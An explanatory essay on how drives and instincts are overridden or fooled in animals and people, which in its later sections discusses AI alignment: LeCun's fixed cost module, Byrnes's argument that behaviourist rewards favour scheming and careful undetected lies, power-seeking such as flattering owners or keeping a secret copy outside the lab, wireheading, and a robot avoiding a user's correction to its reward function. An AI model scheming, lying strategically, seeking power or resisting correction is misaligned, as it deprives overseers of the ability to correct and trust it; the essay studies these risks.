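The brainstem's breathing rhythm also continues while a person holds their breath. The heart usually beats slightly faster as a person breathes in. Parkes and colleagues found that this fluctuation persisted from the start of a breath-hold in ten people, who had breathed extra oxygen so they could hold their breath for several minutes. Parkes concludes that people cannot voluntarily stop the rhythm and can only keep it from moving the chest.

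Nobody knows exactly what triggers the breath that ends a breath-hold, but a simple limit on oxygen or carbon dioxide cannot explain it. In 1954, Fowler let eight people who had reached their breaking point take eight breaths of a gas mixture that lowered their blood oxygen further. They could then hold their breath for another 20 seconds. The urge to breathe had eased even though the oxygen shortage had worsened, so the reflex seems to depend on a proxy for the shortage. Parkes suspects that signals from the diaphragm are involved, partly because numbing the nerves that control it roughly doubled how long three volunteers could hold their breath.

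The planner can delay the breaking point of a breath-hold to some extent. Distractions such as mental arithmetic lengthened breath-holds by 13% to 19%, and people improved by 37% over successive attempts. *The application of breath-holding in sports* divides a breath-hold into an easy phase and a struggle phase, which begins with the first involuntary breathing movement. How long the struggle phase lasts depends partly on the person's tolerance of discomfort.

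Trained divers can hold their breath until they are close to fainting. *Effects of hyperventilation on repeated breath-holding while in a fasting state* cites arterial oxygen pressures of about 20 mmHg at their breaking point, slightly below the level at which people should faint. People without a normal drive to breathe may have no breaking point at all. Parkes describes five patients with a congenital disorder who apparently did not respond to changes in their blood gases. They held their breath almost twice as long as other people of the same age and sex, and the experimenters had to tell four of them to stop.

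### Instinctive drift

Trained animals sometimes return to innate behaviour even though they get less food as a result. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes failures from a business that had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for shows, shop displays and television. For one display, the Brelands rewarded a raccoon with food for putting coins in a metal box. It easily learned to pick up a single coin, but was reluctant to let go. When it had to deposit two coins, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. This behaviour got worse even though it earned no food, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

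Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five for each reward. They did this quickly at first, but over weeks or months, pig after pig began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with its snout and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig might take ten minutes to move four coins about two metres, and it no longer earned enough food in a day. Making the pigs hungrier strengthened the behaviour, so laziness was not the cause.

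The Brelands called this *instinctive drift*, and noticed that the intrusive behaviour always resembled the way the species handles its natural food. Pigs root in the ground, and a raccoon's rubbing may remove the shell from a crayfish. The animals had probably learned that the coins signalled food, and so began to treat them as food. If so, the training itself caused the breakdown, because a stronger association between coins and food would also have triggered the innate routine more strongly.

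The paper reports selected anecdotes without control groups, so it can't show how common drift is. In one exhibit, chickens had to peck a toy capsule off a slide. About a fifth failed because they dragged the capsules into the cage and hammered them on the floor, but the rest mostly performed as trained.

### A drive that reverses what an animal has learned

The rats in the Dead Sea salt experiment also treated a metal lever somewhat like food. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, inserted the lever into the cage just before squirting salt water into a rat's mouth. The water was about three times as salty as the sea. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away when the lever appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

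The team then gave the rats injections that mimic severe sodium deficiency. The next day, the lever appeared without any salt water. The rats approached it the first time they saw it (P = 0.038), and within seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it (P = 0.008). Their interest in a lever that predicted sugar did not rise (P = 0.487), and they continued to ignore one that predicted nothing. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever attracted them less (P = 0.011), although they had not tasted the strong salt water again.

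Earlier experiments found similar reversals with tastes. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes rats that learned to associate a sour or bitter taste with salt. When they later ran short of sodium, they sought out and drank the sour or bitter liquid on its own.

The rats must still have associated the lever with salt, because otherwise they would not have sought it. In terms of Byrnes's thought assessors, the prediction of salt stayed the same and only its value changed. A learned response that depends on a drive in this way can reverse in a day when the drive changes, however many times the animal has practised it.

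### Refusing food

People can refuse food until they die. The review *Intermittent Fasting* records that Terence MacSwiney, the mayor of Cork, died in 1920 after 74 days on hunger strike. Bobby Sands, a member of the Irish Republican Army, died after 66 days in the Maze prison. *Providing health care in politically charged contexts* puts average survival at two to three months for a person of normal weight who takes only fluids, and *From Fasting to Caloric Restriction* gives a range of roughly 40 to 80 days. Prolonged fasting can cause delusions and impair decision-making, so a refusal that began as a considered choice may stop being one.

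People with anorexia nervosa, like hunger strikers, can starve with food within reach. Anorexia is a mental illness in which people restrict what they eat until they are dangerously underweight, and it can be fatal. It is not a choice in the way a hunger strike is, and it may not override a normal hunger drive, since both the illness and the starvation may change how a person experiences hunger.

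### What decides the outcome

Eating requires voluntary movements, and no reflex will carry them out for a person who refuses. Hunger can only make food more attractive, so it acts purely as a drive. Breathing differs because the brainstem can move the diaphragm without the cortex. The urge to breathe acts as a drive at first, but the involuntary breath then replaces the planner's choice, as a safety filter would. The planner has even less influence over the heart. Parkes points out that people can time their breaths to a metronome but cannot time their heartbeats to one, let alone stop them.

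An instinct is also easier to override when the drive builds slowly, because the planner has time to find reasons and support for continuing. The urge to breathe can become overwhelming in under a minute, while a hunger striker has weeks to renew the decision. But a faster drive can sometimes be overridden too, as when a hunger striker also refuses fluids and dies within about a week, even though thirst grows much faster than starvation.

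The mice that learned to ignore the disk also benefited from a connection through which the cortex could retrain the innate circuit. Such a connection has to reach the right cells, and this one led to cells whose inputs could change and whose output could block the escape. Fibres from the higher visual areas also run directly to the superior colliculus, but the mice learned just as well when Mederos and colleagues silenced those fibres. In breath-holding, the voluntary command seems only to block the output of the breathing rhythm, at a point that nobody has located.

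The pigs are harder to explain in these terms. They controlled their own muscles, and hunger gave them a reason to hurry. But they still got food whenever they finally delivered the coins, so they may never have had the kind of experience that teaches an animal to drop an innate response.

Mederos and colleagues suggest that the cortex may have evolved partly to regulate instincts in this way. If so, the gate is itself innate, and evolution would have provided one only where experience can improve on the instinct. A mouse benefits from learning which overhead shadows to ignore, because they are often harmless, but an animal gains nothing from learning to ignore a prolonged lack of oxygen, which is always dangerous.

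## How can an instinct be satisfied or fooled without being overridden?

Reed warblers feed a cuckoo chick because their feeding instinct responds to an open mouth and a begging call, even when these come from a bird that pushed their own young out of the nest. The instinct still controls what the parents do, but it fails because it reacts to a proxy for their own hungry chicks, and a cuckoo can supply that proxy. An animal's learned planner can sometimes fool the animal's own drives in the same way.

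### Supernormal stimuli

Animals may respond more strongly to an exaggerated imitation than to the real thing. Herring gull chicks beg by pecking at the red spot on a parent's bill. In 1950, the biologists Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Biologists call such an object a *supernormal stimulus*, and the chick's response to it is an example of the extremal form of Goodhart's law. The chick's innate detector only has to tell a parent's bill from the other things around a nest. No gull has a bill like the rod, so there was no selection pressure to limit how much redness or contrast a chick responds to.

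About 1% of bird species lay their eggs in other species' nests, according to Dearborn and Lichtenstein (2002). They point out that these chicks can beg less honestly because they have no relatives in the nest. A warbler chick that exaggerates its hunger takes food from siblings that share many of its genes, but a cuckoo chick doesn't have this reason to hold back.

A cuckoo chick fools its foster parents mainly with its call. Reed warblers judge hunger from both the open mouths they see and the calls they hear. A cuckoo has only one mouth to show, so it compensates by sounding like several chicks. Times Higher Education describes an experiment in which Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble replaced a host's brood with a single blackbird chick. The foster parents brought one chick's share of food, but when the team also played recordings of a cuckoo chick, they brought enough for a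 whole brood.

In *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo* (Noble, Davies and colleagues, 1999), robins, dunnocks and reed warblers gave chicks with artificially reddened mouths no more food than other chicks. This was evidence against the previously common assumption that the cuckoo's bright red mouth was the supernormal stimulus.

Even the cuckoo chick's begging call may not work on every host. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, played begging calls for an hour at a time beside barn swallow nests in northeastern China, where cuckoos mostly use the nests of Oriental reed warblers and only occasionally those of swallows. At about 90 nests over three seasons, calls from cuckoos raised by reed warblers made both swallow parents feed their chicks less often than during an hour of silence (P < 0.001 for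 males and P = 0.037 for females). The team had expected the calls to make the swallows bring more food.

The test has some weaknesses. The silent hour always came first, and the cuckoo recordings were about 3.5 decibels quieter than the recordings of swallow chicks. The swallow recordings did not significantly change how often the females fed their young either, so the females may pay little attention to a loudspeaker. If the result holds, the cuckoo's call is fitted to the feeding rule of its usual host, and a host with a slightly different rule can resist it.

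Hosts can also evolve better defences. The review *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* reports that some hosts reject eggs unlike their own, and that the parasites of these hosts have evolved eggs that match almost perfectly. Other hosts accept eggs that look nothing like theirs, possibly because they have not yet evolved to reject them. A feeding rule that is fixed during a bird's lifetime can therefore improve over generations, although the parasite can also evolve in response.

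### A parasite that alters fear

A cuckoo gives its host a false signal from outside, whereas the single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* enters its host's brain and appears to change the response itself. A very simple organism thus influences a much more complex one. The parasite can reproduce sexually only in cats, which catch it by eating infected prey. Vyas (2015), in *Mechanisms of Host Behavioral Change in Toxoplasma gondii Rodent Association*, adds that passing through a cat lets the parasite reach plant-eating animals, which would never catch it from prey.

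A laboratory rat avoids a corner that smells of cat urine even if it has never met a cat. According to the review *Behavioral biology of Toxoplasma gondii infection*, rats infected with this parasite stop avoiding the corner, and some are attracted to it. In *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways in Brains of Toxoplasma gondii*, House, Vyas and Sapolsky (2011) found that infection changed how brain areas involved in innate defence responded to the odour, and that it increased activity in pathways associated with sexual arousal. They describe the effect as specific because infected rats still reacted normally to other predators' odours and in general anxiety tests.

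Later experiments cast doubt on this. In *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*, infected mice approached bobcat urine when it was the only odour available. But when fox and guinea pig odours were also available, they explored those more than uninfected mice did and showed no particular interest in the bobcat odour. The infection seemed to make them generally bolder or more exploratory, a change the title links to brain inflammation. The review *Beyond Latency* also reports that infected rodents moved around more, which could bring them near a cat's scent without any change in how they feel about it.

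*Effects of stress or infection on rat behavior show robust reversals* reports a result in the opposite direction. Infected rats spent 11.6 percentage points less of their time near cat odour than uninfected rats. With only 15 rats, the 95% confidence interval ran from 25.7 points less to 2.5 points more, so the difference could be due to chance. The paper attributes its unusual results to a disturbance in the animals' environment, which suggests that the parasite's influence depends on circumstances.

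There is fairly good evidence that Toxoplasma infection can reduce rodents' fear of cats, but the size and specificity of the effect are uncertain. Vyas calls it only plausible that cats eat infected rodents more often. The parasite doesn't need a model of the rat's plans, because the rat still finds its own food and controls its own body. A small change to one innate response may be enough, and it only has to work often enough for some parasites to reach a cat. A simple device meant to keep a capable planner safe would have to work nearly every time.

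### Sweeteners

People fool their sense of taste with artificial sweeteners. Sucralose activates the tongue's sweetness receptors but supplies almost no energy, so a diet drink satisfies the desire for something sweet without the calories that sweetness usually signals.

The brain also checks for sugar through the gut. In 2020, Charles Zuker's laboratory at Columbia University gave mice a choice between sugar water and water with an artificial sweetener. The mice drank similar amounts of both at first, but within two days they drank almost nothing but sugar water. Sensors in the gut had detected the sugar and signalled the brainstem through the vagus nerve. Mice did not develop the preference when the team silenced the brainstem neurons that receive this signal. Because the gut sensors work independently of taste, they limited how far the sweetener could fool the mice.

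This check does not make people replace every missing calorie. In a Dutch trial published in 2012, de Ruyter and colleagues gave 641 children a daily can of either a sugary or a sugar-free drink. After 18 months, the sugar-free group had gained about 6.4 kilograms on average and the sugary group about 7.4.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. According to Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), the book uses people's liking for the sweetener sucralose as an example of a preference that would have been hard to predict from evolution. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* replies that sucralose moves people closer to evolution's goals, because too much sugar damages health and fertility, and nobody is so preoccupied with eating sweetener that they starve or fail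 to have children. Whether the drive for sweetness has failed therefore depends on whether its purpose was to obtain sugar or to keep the body healthy, which now conflict.

### Electrodes

An electrode can bypass the senses altogether. The psychologist James Olds discovered this when he gave a rat quarter-second bursts of current through an electrode in its brain and noticed that it kept going back to the place where it had received the last one (National Academy of Sciences, *Biographical Memoirs*, 1999). Olds and Milner then let rats give themselves the current (*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, 1954). In Olds's later work, according to a textbook caption from Macmillan, some rats pressed a lever for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour.

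In Byrnes's model, such a current would replace the signal that normally comes from the tongue or another sense organ. The brain would then learn to value the lever as if each press had produced something good. Later experience would not correct the mistake, because every press would bring another genuine reward signal. The animal's other drives may be too weak to stop it from pressing. In 1965, Routtenberg and Lindy gave hungry rats one hour a day to press for either food or stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus chose stimulation and starved.

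The rats needed a surgeon to give them access to this weakness, but human planners can find such access on their own. Heroin acts on the receptors for the body's own opioids, and people have learned to grow opium poppies, refine them into heroin and inject it. AI researchers call it *wireheading* when an agent takes control of its own reward signal.

### Appetite drugs

People can also use this access to their own benefit, for example by taking drugs such as semaglutide. After a meal, the gut releases the hormone GLP-1, which reduces appetite and normally breaks down within minutes. Semaglutide imitates the hormone but lasts about a week, so the appetite circuits keep receiving a signal that usually follows eating.

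In the STEP 1 trial (Wilding et al., 2021), 1,961 adults with obesity or weight-related health problems received weekly injections of either semaglutide or a placebo, along with advice on diet and exercise. After 68 weeks, average body weight had fallen by 14.9% with semaglutide and 2.4% with the placebo. The drug's maker, Novo Nordisk, funded the trial, but ordinary bias can't easily explain such a large difference.

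The drug supplies a signal but does not permanently change the drive, so a person has to continue taking it to keep the weight off. Wilding and colleagues followed some participants for a year after treatment ended, and those who had taken semaglutide regained about two-thirds of the weight they had lost.

Hunger evolved where food could run short. A person with a full refrigerator can predict that it won't, but the drive cannot detect this. The drug makes appetite fit the planner's prediction better. The appetite circuits can't distinguish good reasons for taking the drug from bad ones, so someone with anorexia could misuse it to eat even less. Whether retuning a drive helps or harms therefore depends on the planner's aims, which the drive was supposed to constrain.

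### Contraception

Contraception lets people satisfy the sexual drive without weakening it. In the essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky points out that the brain produces pleasure from sex whether or not it could lead to a child. Pleasure was a good enough proxy for reproduction while sex regularly led to pregnancy. People then learned how conception works and used that knowledge to prevent pregnancy while still having sex.

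Evolution selects for *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Yudkowsky notes that nobody had an explicit concept of this before the twentieth century. Soares argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) that people do not aim at it even now. He asks readers whether they would let somebody replace their enjoyment of scenery with a module better at choosing safe places with plenty of food. Most would refuse, although a being that cared only about fitness would accept. He grants that people love their children, but doubts that they would love them less if the children no longer had genomes.

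Soares separates this observation from his stronger claim that the future would go badly if an AI valued human welfare only in the way that people value genetic fitness. Two goals that lead to similar actions in ordinary circumstances may lead to very different ones when an agent has many more options. Contraception, for example, gave people a new way to pursue pleasure without reproducing.

Some people dispute even the first claim. A participant in *Are humans misaligned with evolution* calls humanity an excellent example of successful alignment because it has been enormously successful at reproducing. Shoshannah Tekofsky, in a comment on Soares's post, argues that the environment has changed too fast for evolution to keep up. Birth control creates selection for people who want children for their own sake, so the mismatch may shrink over generations. Both points are about populations over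 long periods, and neither means that people using contraception today are trying to maximise their fitness.

Most men don't seem to care mainly about spreading their genes. They could have many more children with little effort by donating sperm, which *Contra Dynomight On Sexy In-Laws* calls the winning move in the evolutionary game, yet sperm banks have to pay their donors. Another commenter on Soares's post found that the banks accept only 1% to 10% of applicants, so the opportunity is smaller than it looks. But a man with that goal would presumably still apply, and few men do.

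### Is evolution a good analogy for training?

Most of the disagreement is about what contraception implies for AI. Quintin Pope is a leading researcher in *shard theory*, which Filan (2023) describes as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. In his comments on Soares's post, Pope argues that evolution could not directly choose human values. It could adjust only the brain's learning rules and reward circuits, and each person then formed values through learning. He compares this to trying to send a plane to a particular airport only by changing the shape of its fuselage before takeoff. He also argues that because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, evolution could never have selected for reward circuits that made people value it.

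Developers train neural networks by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly makes small changes to the strengths of a network's connections to improve its output. Pope argues that this shapes a model's values directly, and that the model will already have a concept of human values during training. James Payor objects that gradient descent doesn't have a separate set of values to adjust. Like evolution, it keeps whatever changes improve the results, however they do so. He also thinks our ancestors did have ideas such as having many descendants or the power of a family. Pope replies that people are more likely to value these older ideas than genetic fitness itself, as his account predicts.

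Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that people who use contraception are not like a model that behaves well in training and badly after release. Modern people learned their values in the modern world, rather than learning them on the savannah and then moving to a city, so Pope considers ancestral and modern humans to be two separate training runs. He also estimates that a brain makes more than a billion learning updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes only one. Evolution cannot correct a person who is learning the wrong thing during those years, but a developer can stop and correct a model.

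Alex Turner, who also works on shard theory, questions whether evolution had a definite goal for people to escape. In his comment on the post, he points out that the history of selection fits a goal of spreading any information that makes up a person as well as it fits a goal of spreading genes. Soares had anticipated this and thought it made matters worse, because an AI might find human wishes just as ambiguous. Turner also argues that people's existing values are evidence that at least one kind of learning system can acquire such values easily. In this view, it is more informative to compare a person's innate rewards with what that person comes to care about. People who find affection rewarding usually come to care about particular friends and relatives, and many go on caring even when it requires sacrifice.

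Yudkowsky and Soares agree that training differs from evolution, but they draw a more pessimistic conclusion. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, they note that the instructions evolution produced had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA. They suggest that it was simpler for genes to build people who really cared about their friends than to encode a complete guide to faking it. Gradient descent can store far more patterns in a model, so the model could imitate friendship without feeling it. This is a reason to doubt that a similar reward would give an AI similar values, but their account of how human friendship evolved is speculative.

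Others want to keep the analogy for narrower purposes. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that explaining one event in human history doesn't make evolution irrelevant to every other argument. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* compares training with dog breeding instead, because breeders and developers both choose the environment and what to reward. Most dogs are now friendly to people, but the post notes that a superintelligent dog might still replace humans with owners that dogs liked better.

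Pope's objections are strong against using contraception to predict how a trained model will behave after release, but they have less force on the question of whether a fixed drive can keep a planner on course. The drive that rewards sex is much the same today as it was on the savannah, but it no longer leads to conception as it once did because people learned to get the reward without conceiving. As Pope says, a developer who monitors a model can revise its reward in response to such a discovery. If the reward never changes, the planner is as free as people were to get it without producing the intended result.

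## Can a fixed reward shape what an artificial planner wants?

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed giving machines innate drives. The position paper describes a learned planner whose aims come from a small module that never changes.

### A machine with innate discomfort

In LeCun's architecture, a household robot carrying a pan of hot soup to the table would have a perception module that estimates the state of the kitchen from sensor data. An *actor* proposes a sequence of movements, and a *world model* predicts the states that would follow. A cost module gives each predicted state s a number called its energy, which represents discomfort, and the actor looks for the sequence with the lowest energy.

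The energy is the sum of two terms:

E(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The *intrinsic cost* (IC) is the fixed system. It calculates immediate discomfort from inputs such as the force of a collision, nearby heat or a low battery. LeCun suggests it could also make a robot enjoy human company and praise, and dislike seeing people in pain. The *trainable critic* (TC) predicts the later intrinsic costs of a state. It learns from a memory of past states and the discomfort that followed them, much as Byrnes's thought assessors learn to predict innate signals.

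Suppose the shortest route passes close to a child. The world model predicts no collision in the next two seconds, so IC is 0, but similar passes have often ended in collisions, so the critic adds 6. A longer route has an energy of 1 because it uses more power, and the actor chooses it. The robot takes the first step and then plans again. Every module is differentiable, so the actor can calculate how a small change to each movement would change the energy and use this to improve a plan before trying it in the kitchen.

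LeCun wants neither learning nor outside modification to change the intrinsic cost, so that the robot's behaviour can't drift. But his design includes a configurator, which prepares the other modules for each task and may adjust the intrinsic cost to produce different behaviour at different times. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists how to build and train the configurator among the open questions. If the configurator learns, a learned part will control some settings of the fixed part, as the visual cortex did in the mice that stopped fleeing from the disk.

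### Guardrail objectives

LeCun (2023) later presented the design as *objective-driven AI*. People set an objective for each task, and fixed *guardrail objectives* limit how the planner may achieve it. The soup robot's task objective might measure the distance from the pan to the table, while a guardrail heavily penalizes any plan that brings the pan near a person. In a LinkedIn post in August 2025, LeCun named empathy and submission to humans as guardrails, along with many simpler ones such as not running people over. He compared them to instincts in animals.

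LeCun thinks a planner with guardrails would be easier to control than a language model. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he says developers can fine-tune a language model for common questions but will always miss some of the endless others. A guardrail applies while the planner is choosing, so it also covers situations that weren't in training. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes a talk in Paris in which he called for systems that are “controllable and safe by design”. He told an audience at Brown University that acting without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous (Brown University, 2026).

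LeCun remains confident. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about recent incidents, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents, and said the agents had done exactly what people asked. He also told journalists in Seoul that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets, according to Park Ji-eun (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24.

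Checking plans against a guardrail has the advantage that the planner doesn't first have to learn to follow it. But the guardrail is applied to predicted states, so it misses any harm that the learned world model fails to predict. If the guardrail is only one term among several in the planner's objective, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh it. The Hugging Face incident also illustrates how hard it is to write an objective that excludes every unwanted way of achieving it. Engineers can define a safe distance from a hot pan fairly easily, but they have no comparable formula for empathy.

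### What to put in the cost module

In *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make such a machine controllable or kind.

Engineers could hard-wire a hunger signal that tracks the battery's charge. A capable planner might predict that people will one day refuse to recharge it, which would give it a reason to flatter its owners or find a socket it can use without permission. Pain would give it a similar reason to gain power over anyone who might hurt it, and curiosity a reason to escape dull work. AI researchers use the term *instrumental convergence* for the way very different goals make the same intermediate aims useful, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and preventing changes to the goals themselves.

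Removing hunger, pain and curiosity would not solve the problem. Byrnes thinks a capable learner may need curiosity, and a machine that wanted to design better solar cells would still have a use for power and resources. Treating the machine well might not be enough either, because people cooperate partly out of innate kindness, and a machine with only those three drives would lack it.

A hunger term also treats a means as an end, because the owner wants the battery charged only so that the robot can carry the soup. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix means and ends, because people include their beliefs about how to get what they want.

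Byrnes thinks only some motives lead a planner to seek power. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, which announced the 2026 revision of his series, he attributes the pressure to preferences about the future, especially the distant future. A planner that cared only about the next few minutes would have little time to benefit from extra power. But he expects such a planner to achieve little, so a company that built one would lose out to less cautious competitors.

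LeCun's paper describes the drives for kindness in only a few phrases, so Byrnes has to guess how they would work. People could watch video from a robot's cameras and rate each frame on questions such as whether the people nearby are happy or in pain. Engineers would train a network to predict a weighted average of these ratings, freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost. The network's predicted rating might be very high for a room of people strapped to beds on heroin drips, thanking the robot for more. Byrnes notes that the robot wouldn't necessarily pursue this, just as he doesn't pursue heroin, but he sees no strong reason to think it wouldn't.

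The frozen network may incorrectly score scenes unlike the ones people rated, and the critic may do the same for plans unlike anything in its memory. Planning makes both problems worse, because the planner searches for low costs and will find them where a module has underestimated. Suppose the critic badly underestimates the cost of one plan in a million. A planner that compares ten plans has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of encountering such a plan, while one that compares ten million will almost certainly encounter one and may rank it first.

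Byrnes illustrates the frozen network's weakness with the example of an AI that enjoys films of happy people. The AI starts editing its own films and discovers textures that make the network give them absurdly good scores. It has fooled a network that it cannot change, and now has a reason to stop people from switching the film off.

The post *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* responds to Byrnes by adding an “altruism controller” to LeCun's design. It concedes that the result would not be provably safe, but says the same of most other approaches. Byrnes accepts that kind people are evidence that a brain-like planner can be kind, though their kindness may depend on growing up with a human body in a human community. His objections are stronger against drives meant to produce kindness than against a rule about hot pans, which doesn't require the module to judge anyone's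 feelings.

### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes (2025) expects a sufficiently capable planner to *scheme* if it is trained with what he calls a *behaviourist* reward. Scheming means acting cooperatively while looking for chances to escape control. A reward is behaviourist if it depends only on what the planner visibly does or on the state of the world. Examples include a game score and a person's rating of a chatbot's answer.

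Trainers can punish only the lies they detect. Suppose an honest answer earns 0, every lie gains 2 points, and a detected lie also loses 10. If the trainers detect 90% of clumsy lies, a clumsy lie earns 2 − 0.9 × 10 = −7 on average. If they detect only 5% of careful lies, a careful lie earns 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 on average. The reward therefore discourages clumsy lies but favors careful lies over honesty.

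Trainers could set traps that look like safe opportunities to break the rules, and punish a planner that takes the bait. Byrnes doubts that this would change what the planner wants. A prisoner who has failed to escape several times would still leave if a riot left the gate open and the guards dead. The punishments teach the prisoner which opportunities are real. The comparison is imperfect because the prisoner wanted to leave before the first punishment, whereas training could shape a planner's aims from the start. Byrnes replies that a planner learns about rules partly by breaking them, and that some violations will go undetected and earn a reward.

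Another hope is that training will favour always following the rules, because that is simpler to learn than following them with exceptions. Byrnes replies that game-playing programs already learn exceptions when these affect the score. MuZero, a program from DeepMind, can learn to avoid the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. A more capable planner may find it no harder to learn to follow rules except when nobody will notice.

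The argument applies mainly to planners that get most of their ability from reinforcement learning. In 2025, Byrnes thought the danger was smaller for language models because they still got most of their ability from imitating human text. He was more worried about training on tasks with automatically checkable answers, which had already produced models that lied and cheated.

### How human social drives might avoid the problem

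Some people stay honest when nobody could catch them. Byrnes thinks this is because human social drives respond to thoughts as well as behaviour. He compares these drives to a rudimentary form of *interpretability*, the study of what a neural network represents internally.

His 2024 post *Neuroscience of human social instincts: a sketch* proposes a mechanism. Innate circuits that detect faces and voices train an assessor to recognise thoughts about other people. Other assessors learn from a person's own pain and pleasure, but also respond somewhat when the person imagines someone else's. A circuit in the hypothalamus could combine these signals and make a friend's imagined pain unpleasant. Robbing the friend would then feel bad even with no risk of being caught, because the thief can imagine how the friend will feel.

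This is a conjecture, and such a drive would have its own loopholes. The thief could avoid thinking about the friend, or come to see the friend as an enemy. Curiosity rewards also depend on what happens inside the planner, and Byrnes thinks curiosity makes a planner harder to control, so that dependence alone doesn't make a reward safe. He also admits that he hasn't explained exactly how his pessimistic argument fails for people.

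### Pointing a reward at a learned concept

Like Byrnes, Alex Turner argues in his 2022 essay *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes cannot attach a reward directly to a concept the brain has not yet learned. A fear of death, for example, must develop through learning guided by simpler innate signals.

This counts against any plan to hard-wire empathy as a safeguard, because an engineer cannot locate the concept of another person's welfare in a network that hasn't learned it yet. But most people come to care about their families even though their genes never specified the concept, so a crude reward and the right experience can sometimes produce a sophisticated value.

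Byrnes thinks the details of the innate rewards matter a great deal, because he traces even compassion to them. In his revised series, he points out that if engineers fixed MuZero's reward at zero, it would act randomly forever and never start fighting for justice. He also cites people who lack normal compassion as evidence that a capable brain can develop without it. Engineers would therefore have to find out which crude signals lead to kindness, and in what environment.

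### Whether a trained planner aims at reward

In another 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that a trained planner need not want reward. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded each time it puts rubbish in a bin may come to want tidy rooms, or full bins, without caring about the reward signal. If it never considered tampering with the signal, training never strengthened that idea.

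Turner's claim gives reason to doubt both that every capable planner will try to seize control of its reward and that writing the right reward will produce the right aim. Two robots with the same reward could learn different aims from different experiences. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to algorithms that learn a policy directly from rewards, without using a model to plan. The essay therefore applies less well to LeCun's planner, which uses its cost module to choose between plans.

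Byrnes largely agrees with Turner about planners that work like brains, because such planners judge a plan by learned predictions rather than by calculating the reward it would bring. A person may know that heroin would feel wonderful and still not want to take it. Wireheading is therefore possible but not inevitable. Byrnes still expects powerful reinforcement learning to produce planners that find ways to score well. His argument about scheming doesn't require them to want reward itself, because a planner that wanted to write an excellent scientific paper would also benefit from having a secret copy of itself outside the laboratory.

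Whether planners come to seek reward may depend on their training. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it was rare at first. This makes sense because thinking about reward can help with any task, while a motive such as keeping rooms tidy helps with only a few. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports early signs of similar motives in real AI models. Turner's argument shows that reward-seeking is avoidable, but not that developers will avoid it in practice.

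### When a planner can alter its reward function

If a planner does aim at reward, whether it has a reason to tamper depends on how it scores its plans. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses this using a robot that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Suppose its reward function gives 1 point for each diamond in the area at the end and subtracts 1 for each rock. The robot can leave the function intact and deliver three diamonds, or it can alter the function so that rocks also earn 1 point, then deliver one diamond and five rocks, which are closer.

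| Plan | Result | Score by the future function | Score by the present function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the function intact | 3 diamonds | 3 | 3 |
| Alter the function | 1 diamond, 5 rocks | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 − 5 = −4 |

A planner that maximises the reward it will receive alters its reward function, because doing so earns it 6 instead of 3. A planner that judges the same results by its present reward function leaves that function intact, because altering it would score −4 and leaving it alone scores 3. In general, let Sₜ be the state at time t, Θₜ the settings of the reward function at that time, and k the present moment. The first planner maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future times, so it can raise its score by changing Θₜ. The second maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), and nothing it does now can change Θₖ.

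Judging plans by the present reward function can also protect a mistake in that function. In one version of the example, the function wrongly rewards rocks, but the user will correct it if the robot passes by. A planner that foresees how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, because the correction is as harmful as tampering when judged by the present function.

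Everitt and colleagues describe a planner without this incentive. It plans as if its current reward function will control all its later actions, even though the function may change. Changing the function therefore doesn't affect its forecasts, and it has no reason to seek or avoid a change. In the example, it doesn't avoid the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect a good function from accidental damage.

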